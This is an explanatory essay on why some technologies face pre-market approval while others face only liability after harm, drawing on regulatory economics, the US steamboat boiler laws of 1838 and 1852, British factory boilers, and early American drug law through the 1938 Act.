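# Why some technologies need approval before sale and others face only lawsuits after harm

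## Permission before sale and payment after harm

Governments control the dangers of products mainly in two ways. Under pre-market approval, a maker may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and given permission. Under liability, the maker can sell without waiting for permission, but if the product hurts someone, a court can order the maker to compensate that person. The choice between the two affects how quickly people can use a technology and who pays when it causes harm. Governments now face this choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

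Medicines and phone apps lie near opposite ends of the range. An American drug company runs its trials, sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and waits for a decision. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fiscal year 2027 fee of $4,600,753, due on submission, for an application that requires clinical data. The agency aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, according to *What is PDUFA*, a guide from the biotechnology trade outlet Bio.News. Before Congress introduced the fees in 1992, approvals often took more than two years.

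Apple reviews new iPhone apps before offering them in its store. According to Apple's *App Review*, 90% of submissions are reviewed in less than 24 hours. Reviewers look for problems such as crashes, broken links and missing privacy policies. This permission comes from a store deciding what to stock, and the same developer could put a desktop program on a website without asking anyone. The state is involved mostly in special cases, such as apps that work with medical hardware, for which Apple asks for a copy of the regulatory clearance.

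### The instruments between them

Legislators have at least five options between no rule and a ban. These differ in who has to prove what, and in who bears the losses in the meantime.

| Instrument | What it requires | Who must prove what | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing; the maker sells and owes victims nothing | Nobody | There is no delay; victims bear the harm |
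| Disclosure | The maker tells buyers about the risks, usually on a label | Buyers judge the risk for themselves; an enforcer must show that the maker hid or misstated it | Hardly anyone |
| Liability | The maker compensates people it has harmed, if a court orders it | The injured person must prove the harm and its cause | The injured person, who waits for the court |
| Standards with self-certification | The maker declares that its product meets official standards, and the regulator checks afterwards | The regulator must justify the standard, then show that a product falls short of it | The public, since sales go on while the regulator writes the standard |
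| Notification | The maker tells the regulator before selling, and may go ahead unless the regulator objects in time | The maker supplies the evidence; the regulator must find grounds to object | The maker, up to the deadline |
| Pre-market approval | The maker waits for permission | The maker must prove that the product is acceptable | The maker, and buyers who would have benefited |
| Ban | Nobody may sell the product | Whoever wants to end the ban | Makers and buyers, indefinitely |

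A true absence of rules, shown in the first row, is rarer than it looks. When legislators write no special rule for a product, ordinary liability still applies unless something blocks lawsuits, such as a contract in which the buyer gives up the right to sue.

How much an injured person has to prove depends on the form of liability. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if the victim shows that it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays even if it took reasonable care.

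Approval is closely related to type approval, licensing and standard setting. In type approval, a regulator or its delegate tests and approves a design before anyone sells copies of it. A licence is official permission to do something, such as fly an airliner or run a reactor, and the authority can refuse, limit or withdraw it. Standard setting is looser than either because the regulator writes rules that products must meet but doesn't approve each product. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards before selling them, while aircraft need type approval.

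If a regulator does nothing, products governed by its standards can still be sold under existing rules, but products that need its approval cannot be sold. Under a notification system, a company can sell its product if the regulator doesn't object by a deadline. For example, a company with a new plastic, coating or adhesive that will touch food must notify the FDA, and can legally sell the material if the agency has not objected within 120 days, according to FDA's *About the FCS Review Program*.

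The burden of proof can decide a case by itself. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) compares two American agencies that deal with chemically similar poisons. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's workplace limit on benzene because the agency had to show that the limit would reduce a significant risk and had not done so. Employers did not have to show that their workplaces were safe. The FDA, by contrast, can reject a new food additive without showing such a risk, on the ground that nobody has proved the additive safe to its satisfaction.

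Requiring approval also shifts the cost of finding out whether a product is safe onto its maker. In Huber's example, a pesticide needs $20 million of tests but would earn its maker only $19 million, so the maker never submits it, however safe it is. Testing costs favour products with big markets, so Huber expected pesticides to become less specific and nuclear plants larger. Delay hurts a company waiting for approval because its patent is running down, whereas a company facing a new standard saves the cost of complying for as long as its lawyers can delay the standard.

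One technology can fall under several of these instruments at once, which Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, described as normal practice. Drug companies must test before they sell and still face strict liability afterwards. Zoning keeps a cement works away from a hospital, and the hospital can also sue over the dust. Whether a regulator's permission protects a maker in court depends on preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law, including state-law claims for damages. Preemption does not follow an obvious pattern. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, contrast *Riegel v. Medtronic*, in which the Supreme Court held that FDA approval blocked claims against the maker of a medical device, with *Wyeth v. Levine*, in which it held that approval did not block claims against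 the maker of a drug.

### When liability is enough

The standard economic analysis of the choice is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. It names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better.

- **Knowledge of the risk.** If the maker knows more than the regulator about the danger and the cost of reducing it, this favours liability, which leaves the decision about precautions to the maker. If the regulator knows more, it favours regulation.
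- **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed what the injurer owns, this favours regulation. Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court might award.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** If victims may never sue, this also favours regulation.
- **Administrative cost.** This usually favours liability, because courts have work to do only when someone has come to harm.

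The middle two can be explained with arithmetic. Suppose a firm's product has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in harm, and a $500,000 precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 million, so the precaution is worth its cost.

A firm that could pay the $100 million, and that expected its victims to sue, would buy the $500,000 precaution out of self-interest. If the firm has only $10 million in assets, its victims can collect no more than that, even if a court awards them $100 million. With a 1% chance of harm, the firm's expected bill is $100,000, so it saves $400,000 on average by going without the precaution. This is true under both strict liability and negligence, since the firm saves money even if it is certain to lose in court. On these figures, liability gives the firm a financial reason to buy the precaution only if it has more than $50 million in assets.

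A rich firm can end up in nearly the same position. If it has the full $100 million but only a one-in-five chance of being sued after an accident, its expected bill is 1% × 20% × $100 million, or $200,000, so it too skips the precaution. The chance might be that low because the harm appears long after exposure, which makes its cause hard to prove. A person with lung cancer, for example, may have no way to tell whether the workplace, medical X-rays or chance was responsible. Or the harm may be spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worth the trouble.

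Courts can make up for a low chance of a lawsuit by raising awards, but only against firms that can pay them. If a court knows that only one victim in five sues, it could award five times the harm, or $500 million. A firm able to pay that much would again face an expected bill of $1 million. The firm with $100 million could not pay it, so its expected bill would stay at $200,000. Larger awards also wouldn't change the expected bill of a firm that can pay only $10 million.

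A regulator can avoid both problems by ordering firms to take the precaution, because they must then buy it regardless of what they own or whether victims would sue. But the regulator has to know which firms need it. Suppose other firms' products look the same from outside but carry a risk of only 0.1%. Their expected harm is $100,000, so the order wastes $400,000 on each of them. If these safer firms outnumber the dangerous ones by two to one, ordering every firm to buy the precaution costs $500,000 per firm and prevents an average of only $400,000 of harm. Liability would have led only the dangerous firms to buy it, provided firms could pay for the harm they caused and their victims sued.

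Enforcement adds further costs. An inspector has to check every firm, whereas a court would hear about an average of one accident among a hundred of the dangerous firms, and none if they all took the precaution. Shavell (2012) builds on this difference in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, noting that officials ordinarily check compliance with regulation whether or not harm has occurred.

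### Using both at once

Since the two approaches fail for different reasons, it may pay to combine them. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out how. In the paper's numerical example, firms would cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm in an accident. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range and so has to set one minimum level of care for everybody. With no liability, the best minimum is $86.12 of spending on care. That is right for a firm that would cause the average harm of $55,000, and it is too much for the safer firms and too little for the more dangerous ones. Shavell then varied the firms' assets and the chance of a lawsuit:

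| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better of the two alone | Best minimum with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top row, the minimum can be as low as $70 because the threat of lawsuits makes most firms spend more than that. The rule raises spending only for firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. In the bottom row, the threat is too weak to push any firm above the minimum, so adding liability to regulation gains nothing.

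Shavell also considered firms that underestimate a danger the regulator knows more about. Liability gives such firms too little reason to take care, even when they can pay for the harm, so the best minimum standard of care is higher. This matters for products whose dangers show up only in medical or ecological research that an individual maker may not follow.

Kolstad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from another weakness of liability. In their model, every firm can pay damages and every victim sues, but firms do not know how much care a court will later consider reasonable. Extra care reduces accidents and makes a court more likely to find the firm's care sufficient. If firms know the court's standard almost exactly, exceeding it by a small margin greatly reduces their risk of liability, so they take more care than is worthwhile. If the standard is very uncertain (their example,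 in 1987, was genetic engineering), a little extra care barely changes that risk. Firms then count on a fair chance of escaping liability and take too little care.

A regulatory minimum helps in the second situation because it rules out the lowest guesses about what a court would accept. Fear of lawsuits then leads firms to take more care than the minimum requires, so the minimum should be lower than the ideal level of care. In the first situation, a minimum makes things worse because firms were already too cautious. This assumes that firms know the regulator's minimum exactly and that the regulator always enforces it. That is optimistic for a new technology, because whatever makes the courts unsure may well make the regulator unsure too.

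### Which regime works better, and which regime a technology got

Shavell's four determinants help assess which regime works better. Which regime a technology got is a separate, historical question, though people often confuse the two. The fact that drugs need approval does not show that approval is the best way to control them. It is also not evidence against approval if legislators had poor reasons for introducing it or drug companies lobbied for it.

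Shavell openly connected the two questions. In the 1984 article, he calls societies' choices between liability and regulation "socially rational" when viewed broadly. If so, regulation should appear where harm is latent, makers could not pay for the worst harm they might cause, or the regulator knows more than they do. The 1983 paper gives supporting examples. Someone who fells a tree onto a neighbour's garage knew more about the tree than any official, can probably pay for the garage, and cannot hide who did it, so the law leaves tree-felling to the courts. Dams and asbestos differ on nearly every count, and the law regulates them. These examples are apt, but they are easy cases. A harder test would be a technology with the features of asbestos that legislators left to the courts for decades. Shavell himself described the fit between theory and practice as very approximate and mentioned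 the pressure of interest groups.

Several rival explanations make different predictions.

**Powerful firms can beat the courts.** In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue that the United States moved from lawsuits to regulators between 1887 and 1917 because large corporations had learned to subvert justice through bribery, influence over who became a judge, or simply better lawyers and years of delay. The argument holds even if regulators are as corruptible as judges, because it depends on the size of the penalties. To make the firm in the earlier example buy its $500,000 precaution, a court that acts only after an accident must threaten it with more than $50 million. An inspector with an even chance of noticing that the precaution is missing needs a fine of only a little over $1 million. If the firm can escape any penalty for $10 million, it will do so when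 it faces a $50 million penalty, but it will pay a $1 million fine. However rich it is, the firm is in effect as judgment-proof as one with only $10 million in assets.

As firms grew, the damages they faced rose faster than the cost of subverting a court. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore predict that regulation follows the growth of firms. An incomplete survey from 1832 found 106 American manufacturers with assets above $100,000; by 1917, 278 firms had more than $20 million. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that Shavell's account implies less regulation as firms grow, since richer firms can pay for the harm they do. That is a little unfair to Shavell, who noted that even a large firm can do more harm than it could pay for.

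The evidence for subversion is mixed. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and in about 40% of cases they received nothing. But under the legal doctrines of the time, a fellow worker's carelessness was enough to clear the employer, so an honest judge would also have awarded many of those families nothing. Glaeser and Shleifer anticipate this objection and say that the mechanism does not matter to them, only that the firms did not pay.

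**Courts are unpredictable.** Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that courts' mistakes deter firms whose products would benefit society. A product might carry the same 1% chance of a $100 million accident, but with no precaution that would reduce it. Under negligence, its maker should owe nothing. If courts wrongly blame the maker one time in five, its expected liability is $200,000. A firm that hopes to earn only $150,000 will not sell the product, even if it is worth several million dollars to the public. A regulator who examines the product beforehand and declares it safe can remove the firm's fear of being wrongly held liable.

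Schwartzstein and Shleifer's account predicts regulation where courts err often and where the public gains much more from a product than its maker does. It also predicts that the regulator's permission should block lawsuits when those gains are large enough, which they suggest might suit vaccines and other medicines but not aircraft. The Supreme Court has refused to let FDA approval block claims over drugs, so their account describes the law poorly on this point, though it may still be good advice.

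**New products have no one to defend them.** Neither of these theories, nor Shavell's, does much to explain why some regulated products need approval while others need only meet a standard, but Huber's does. Huber observed that Congress generally sets standards for old risks and "screens" new ones, meaning that it requires approval in advance. Coal plants, for example, had to meet standards, while nuclear plants needed approval. Even within food law, natural foods escape the scrutiny that new additives receive.

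Huber attributed the different treatment of old and new products to political opposition. A strict rule for an existing product angers manufacturers who have to rebuild their factories and customers who lose something they are used to. If a new product never reaches the market, industry avoids the field and the people who would have gained from the product don't know what they have lost. Huber doubted that the difference arose because people understand old risks better, since scientists were still arguing about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. If Huber's explanation is right, legislators will require approval for a technology when they act before it has many makers and users, and set standards when they act later. It would count against the explanation if lawmakers imposed an approval requirement on an entrenched product or left a new and frightening one alone.

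**Disasters prompt regulation.** *Efficient Regulation* (Shleifer 2010) reviews the view that politicians introduce regulation under public pressure after a crisis, whether or not something else would work better. The obvious example is the American drug law of 1938, which followed a mass poisoning by a medicine in 1937. If this view is right, we would expect new rules soon after a conspicuous catastrophe, while technologies that harm people slowly or invisibly would be left to the courts. Shavell's reasoning supports nearly the opposite approach to latent harm. Disasters may well explain when a law passed without explaining why it took the form it did. Comparing similar disasters that led to different kinds of law would help explain the form.

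In George Stigler's 1971 theory, established firms capture their regulators and use them to raise prices and keep competitors out. The theory predicts that these firms will lobby for approval requirements, and that the burden will fall mostly on newcomers. Glaeser and Shleifer think it fails for the years before 1917, when the pressure for regulation came from the public and populist politicians. Shleifer adds that the richest and most democratic countries regulate heavily, which would be odd if regulation mainly served established firms. But such regulation might survive in a democracy because, as Huber points out, consumers never learn what they are missing.

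Firms may lobby for regulation because a regulator's approval would protect them from erratic courts, so their lobbying does not by itself prove Stigler's claim that incumbents capture regulation. The number of new firms entering the market after regulation arrives is better evidence. It should rise if regulation protects makers from unpredictable lawsuits and fall if incumbents have captured it.

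## Steamboat boilers

Steamboats reached the Mississippi in 1811, and within twenty years the river towns depended on them for trade. Steamboat boilers sometimes exploded, and Congress passed two laws in response. The first, in 1838, relied mainly on lawsuits and prosecutions after an explosion. The second, in 1852, required federal inspectors to test the boilers of passenger boats before the boats could run.

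### Why boilers burst

On older boats, the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at landings because raising steam again took time. The water level then fell, the fire heated bare metal, and the weakened boiler could burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives this as the reason explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks.

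Some steamboat engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. Rivermen knew that low water in a boiler was dangerous, but not why. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate boiler explosions. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

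Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team ran experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. They also found that injecting water into an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and that injecting more water lowered it further. Many people had believed that the water would flash into high-pressure steam and burst the boiler. The Institute published the report in its own journal but printed only 500 separate copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

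Passengers could not inspect the boiler metal, and a boat's reputation was a poor guide to its safety. *Blood and Steam* (White 2019) describes the *Moselle* as the most admired steamboat of its day. It was unusually full when it left Cincinnati in April 1838, because people wanted to experience its speed. One man got off in protest at the crew's carelessness. All four boilers then exploded, killing 81 people according to White and 151 according to Langlois and colleagues. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law ten weeks later.

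### The 1838 Act

Several states, beginning with Alabama in 1826, already had inspection laws. These had little effect because they covered only travel within each state, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains.

Section 13 was the most unusual part of the federal law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Normally, a scalded passenger who sued for negligence had to show what the crew had done wrong. Under section 13, the explosion was "full prima facie evidence" of negligence, so the passenger would win unless the owner proved that nobody had been negligent, a defense that strict liability would not have allowed.

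Under section 12, any captain, engineer, pilot or other employee whose carelessness killed someone on board was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour.

The Act also required a licence, which depended on an inspection of the boilers every six months and of the hull every year (sections 3 to 6). The owner or master asked the local federal judge to appoint inspectors, called them in, and paid each $5. Since these fees were an inspector's only income from the job, a strict inspector risked losing business. The Act barred anyone with an interest in making boilers from inspecting them, but it did not specify how to examine a boiler or when to fail it. The inspectors recorded whether they thought the boilers were "sound and fit for use", and the owner posted a copy on board.

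They also had no power to test a boiler under pressure or to limit how much steam it carried, as a federal judge later explained in *United States v. Farnham* (1853). Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough inspection nearly useless without a pressure test. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent anyway.

### Why the liability rule disappointed

Few victims sued. Langlois and colleagues attribute this partly to attitudes towards lawsuits at the time and partly to owners' poverty, which left many of them unable to pay damages. Small partnerships owned most boats. In 1840 about half had two to four owners, and a sixth had one. Partners generally did not have limited liability, but this did not help victims if the partners had little money. The explosion might also have destroyed their most valuable asset, the boat.

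If the victim died, there might be nobody who could sue. Bereaved families in Ohio had no claim until the state passed a statute in 1851, so before then an owner could owe more for scalding a passenger than for killing one. The state's highest court noted this change in the law in *Bradley v. Northern Transportation Co*, a case about a ship's cook killed by an explosion.

A slave owner in Louisiana could claim damages for the death of an enslaved person, because the law treated that person as property. *Porée v. Cannon* arose from the explosion of the steamboat *Louisiana* in November 1849, which killed an enslaved man weighing freight on another boat about thirty feet away. The engineer on duty, who might have explained what happened, was also dead. The boilers had passed inspection within the previous six months and, on the evidence, would have passed again that day. The defence argued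 that electricity had probably caused the explosion and that no amount of care could have prevented it.

The court thought low water was more likely, because the wreckage showed signs of great heat. It admitted that the science was unsatisfactory and that it might have felt "some embarrassment" without section 13, which required the defendant to disprove negligence. The defendant had not done so. The slave owner won $900, but the appeal did not end until 1859, almost ten years after the explosion.

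Section 13 also helped King, a passenger scalded and disabled for life by steam in 1851 while two Californian boats were racing for passengers. The crew said they had been carrying much less steam than the inspectors allowed. In *Steamboat New World et al. v. King*, the Supreme Court did not accept the word of those responsible for the race as enough to disprove negligence, and King kept his award of $2,500. In these two cases the rule solved the problem of proof, as Congress had intended. It could not create a claim for passengers who died or give owners more money to pay damages, and it did not help victims who never went to court.

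Section 13 applied only to civil suits, so prosecutors could not rely on it. In *Farnham*, they charged the captain of the *Reindeer* with manslaughter after its boiler exploded at a dock on the Hudson. The Act required captains to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, and the captain had not ordered it opened. But the jury also had to find that the closed valve, rather than a hidden defect in the boiler, had caused the explosion. The jurors could not agree, and the judge discharged them.

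A review in the Claremont Review of Books argues that steamboat owners already had powerful reasons to prevent explosions but did not know how. If so, the stronger legal threat introduced in 1838 would have achieved little, however wealthy the owners were.

### The 1852 Act

Congress replaced the inspection system in an amending Act of August 1852. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, and each major port had a local inspector of hulls and another of boilers. All received government salaries. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year, depending on the boat's size, but the money went to the Treasury, so an inspector no longer lost income by failing a boat.

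Inspectors now had to test every boiler before its first use and once a year afterwards by pumping in water at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. Water was safer than steam for this test because a boiler that fails under water pressure usually leaks or tears, while one that fails under steam can explode. A new high-pressure boiler of the standard size was limited to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, so inspectors tested it at 165.

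The boat also needed a reliable way to supply its boilers with water, whether or not it was moving. Engineers and pilots needed a one-year licence, which inspectors could revoke for negligence. The inspectors could summon witnesses and order repairs between annual inspections. If a boat failed inspection, it could not legally carry passengers until the owner fixed the fault or won an appeal to a supervising inspector.

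The law required approval of each boat rather than of a design, including boats already in service. On Huber's theory, an established industry could have fought off such a requirement. East coast owners did tend to oppose legislation, but western owners wanted a new inspection system and pressed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing let owners pass on some of the cost of training and selecting engineers, or stopped competitors from saving money by hiring unqualified ones. Campbell, in *The New Steamboat Law at the West*, a letter from Louisville, thought the engineers objected "mainly because the law objects to them".

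Victims could still sue after inspection began. Langlois and colleagues write that Congress dropped the presumption of negligence in 1852 at the owners' urging, but the 1852 Act repealed only earlier provisions that it suspended or contradicted, and it did not mention section 13, which contained the presumption. As late as 1881, in *Posey v. Scoville and others*, a federal court still treated an explosion as prima facie evidence of negligence. The court also held that failing to have a repaired boiler tested was negligent, so the inspection rules gave victims another way to prove negligence.

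### Did the laws make boats safer?

The historian John G. Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), described the explosions as the failure of an unregulated industry. In his account, they killed so many people that the public and scientifically informed reformers overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) similarly credits the two Acts with greatly reducing explosions and deaths.

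Langlois and colleagues objected that nobody had checked whether the unregulated industry was in fact getting more dangerous. They combined corrected records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Grouped into periods that end with the two Acts, their annual figures give these totals and rates:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
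|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–31 | 34 | 271 | 44 | 349 |
| 1832–38 | 61 | 723 | 22 | 257 |
| 1839–45 | 61 | 450 | 10 | 77 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 1,107 | 8 | 101 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2 | 28 |

The explosion rate had fallen by about four-fifths before the 1852 Act. The public could easily have missed this, because traffic grew so quickly that the number of explosions still rose. Langlois and colleagues also point out that, per mile travelled, the risk of dying in a boiler explosion was of the same order as the risk of dying in a car accident for much of the twentieth century. Their figures leave out fires, collisions with submerged trees and other causes of death on steamboats.

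The new rules took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853. Explosions fell from 16 in 1852, which killed 238 people, to five in 1853, which killed 10. Deaths per billion person-miles fell from 117 to 4. That comparison overstates the law's effect, since 1853 was an exceptionally good year and explosions killed 114 people in 1854. But from 1853 to 1860, the rates of explosions and deaths were both more than 70% lower than in the seven years before.

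To separate the Act's effect from the existing trend, Langlois and colleagues ran a regression that allowed for the passage of time, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. The explosion rate after 1852 was about 65% lower than these factors would predict, and the death rate about 83% lower. When they tested 1848 and 1850 as false start dates for the law, they found no significant effect. They also projected the pre-1852 pattern forward, which gave about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that happened. The gap between projected and actual explosions shrank from 17 in 1853 (22 against five) to four in 1860 (10 against six), so the Act may have brought forward some improvements that would have come anyway.

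Other changes make it harder to isolate the law's effect. In the years just before 1852, many boats adopted the "doctor" pump, which kept feeding the boilers when the boat stopped. Glass water gauges and stronger boiler heads also came into use. But the Act spread some of these improvements by requiring gauges and a constant supply of water.

Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect from the 1838 Act, but their annual figures leave some room for doubt. Each year from 1833 to 1838, there were between 20 and 26 explosions per billion person-miles. The rate dropped to 10 in 1839 and never again went above 15. A regression that fits one smooth trend to the whole period can hide a sudden drop like this. The Act might have caused the drop, but so might the shock of the *Moselle* explosion or the slow spread of knowledge about boilers.

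Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. This is plausible for the long decline, but they did not test it, and the timing gives it little support. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings. There were 42 explosions in the next three years, about as many as in the previous three. The evidence that inspection improved safety is much better. The 1852 Act does seem to have worked, although Burke was wrong that the industry was becoming steadily more dangerous.

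### British factory boilers

Britain regulated boilers on passenger steamships and trains but left the safety of most factory boilers to their owners (Bartrip, *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, 1980). Recorded deaths from boiler explosions on land rose from 209 in the 1840s to 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s, partly because there were more boilers and better records.

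Lawsuits did little to restrain the owners. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion." Few injured workers could afford to sue, and a fellow worker's carelessness could defeat their claim, as in America. An engineer told the same committee in 1871 that he knew of no case brought against a boiler user under the 1846 Act, which let bereaved families sue.

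Manufacturers set up a private alternative. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester whose inspectors examined members' boilers for an annual fee. One of its aims was to remove any excuse for government inspection. It invited 635 firms to join, and 271 did. Some stayed away because the association paid nothing if a boiler it had inspected exploded. From 1859, rival companies sold inspection together with insurance, which gave them a financial reason to inspect well. In 1864 the association had to offer a similar guarantee.

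Insurance did not always lead to careful inspection. Factory owners often bought a token policy, perhaps for £100, to get the inspection cheaply, and insurers sometimes decided that such a small risk was not worth a visit. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could only refuse to renew the policy. Some owners kept using these boilers, occasionally with disastrous results.

Privately inspected boilers had a good safety record, but this may be partly because careful owners were more likely to pay for inspection. In 1870 inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers.

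A parliamentary committee considered compulsory inspection in 1870 and 1871. Its chairman sat on the committee of the Manchester association, and nine of its members represented Lancashire, where the private inspection business was based. The parliamentary committee rejected compulsion, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety. Instead, it proposed that the user of a burst boiler should have to prove that the cause was beyond his control, much as Congress had done in 1838. Parliament did not adopt this proposal. In 1882 it passed an Act that provided for official inquiries after explosions, but not for inspections beforehand.

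Deaths had already been falling since about 1870, even as the number of boilers grew. They averaged 71 a year in the 1860s and 33 a year from 1881 to 1885. Bartrip finds the fall difficult to explain. Possible causes include better construction, such as the switch from wrought iron to stronger mild steel, as well as private inspection, better medical care, more careful managers and workers, and an 1880 law on employers' liability. He does not say which mattered most.

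## Drugs

Congress took sixty years and four laws to move to full pre-market approval of drugs, compared with fourteen years to move from lawsuits to compulsory inspection of steamboats. Each drug law changed who had to prove what, and what happened if officials did nothing.

| Law | Products | Who had to prove what | If officials did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | Vaccines, antitoxins and similar products | The maker had to satisfy officials before it got a licence | The product stayed off the market |
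| 1906 | All drugs | The government had to prove that a drug was adulterated or its label false | Sales continued |
| 1938 | New drugs | The maker had to submit evidence of safety; officials had to find grounds to object | Sales could begin after 60 days |
| 1962 | New drugs | The maker had to prove that the drug was safe and that it worked | The drug stayed off the market |

### Vaccines and labels

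In 1901 contaminated smallpox vaccine and diphtheria antitoxin gave American children tetanus, and several died. The Biologics Act of 1902 required makers of such products to get federal permission for the product, the factory and the manufacturing process. *History of Federal Regulation*, an account by critics of the FDA, describes this as the country's first pre-market control. However, steamboat inspectors had been doing something similar for boilers since 1852.

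Other medicines came under a much weaker law, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which did not require approval before sale. Labels had to state how much alcohol, opium, morphine or cocaine a medicine contained. Sellers of drugs listed in the U.S. Pharmacopoeia, a privately published book of standards, had to meet those standards or disclose the difference. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2004) attributes the Act to reformers, producers who wanted an advantage over competitors, and journalists and officials who gained from public alarm.

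The government soon lost much of its power over false cures. It prosecuted the seller of "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", and in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress responded in 1912 by banning "false and fraudulent" claims, so prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to deceive. The maker of Banbar, a harmless extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics, was acquitted under this rule, although diabetics who took it instead of insulin could die.

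### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an effective new treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and in early September the company began sending out 633 shipments.

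Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. Ballentine (1981) points out in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that medical journals had already reported this and that a few animal tests would have confirmed it. But the law did not require Massengill to run tests or read the journals, and selling a poisonous drug was not in itself illegal.

On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa that patients were dying. Its laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October from a New York physician. By then Massengill had sent telegrams to get the product back, without warning that it could kill, and the agency made the company send stronger ones.

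Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. Some prescriptions identified the patient only by a note such as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". In South Carolina an inspector found a bottle on a grave, where the family had left the dead man's medicines, as was the custom. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The rest killed 105 patients, according to Wax (1995), *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*.

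The FDA could legally seize the rest only because Massengill had called it an "elixir". An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none, so the agency could charge the company with misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no charge to bring. After the deaths, Watkins killed himself, and the company's owner said that there had been no error in manufacture and that he felt no responsibility.

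*History of Federal Regulation* correctly notes that the usual account of the Massengill case leaves out tort law, under which victims successfully sued the company for gross negligence. But the threat of a lawsuit already existed when Massengill shipped the elixir, and it did not lead the company to pay for inexpensive animal tests. Shavell's reasoning about firms that underestimate a danger fits this case better than his reasoning about latent harm, since the victims fell ill within weeks and a laboratory quickly found the cause.

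### How much the disaster explains

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, eight months after the deaths, but a bill had been before it since June 1933. This makes the Act harder to explain simply as a response to disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses the Act to test that explanation, which it treats as a "tragedy narrative" that competes with the theory of regulatory capture.

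David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first bill, recorded its progress in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (1939). The Senate passed versions in 1935 and March 1937, and the House passed one in 1936, all before anyone had taken the elixir. Cavers thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass; the dispute was over how strong it would be.

Three disputes held up the bill. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing the same product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission wanted to keep control of advertising. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticide sprays, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on these poisons. None of these disputes concerned approval of drugs before sale, because the bill did not provide for it. The drafters had been told to work within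 the FDA's existing policing role, and Cavers believed that a licensing system would be politically unworkable and doubted that the science was ready for one.

Cavers calls the elixir tragedy "directly responsible" for the bill's new section on drugs. Senator Royal Copeland, the bill's sponsor, introduced a separate measure that required an official finding that a drug was "not unsafe" before anyone could sell it, unless the drug was generally recognised as safe. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938. Congress then put a similar House measure into the main bill. In the final version, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so it counts as notification under the definitions used here.

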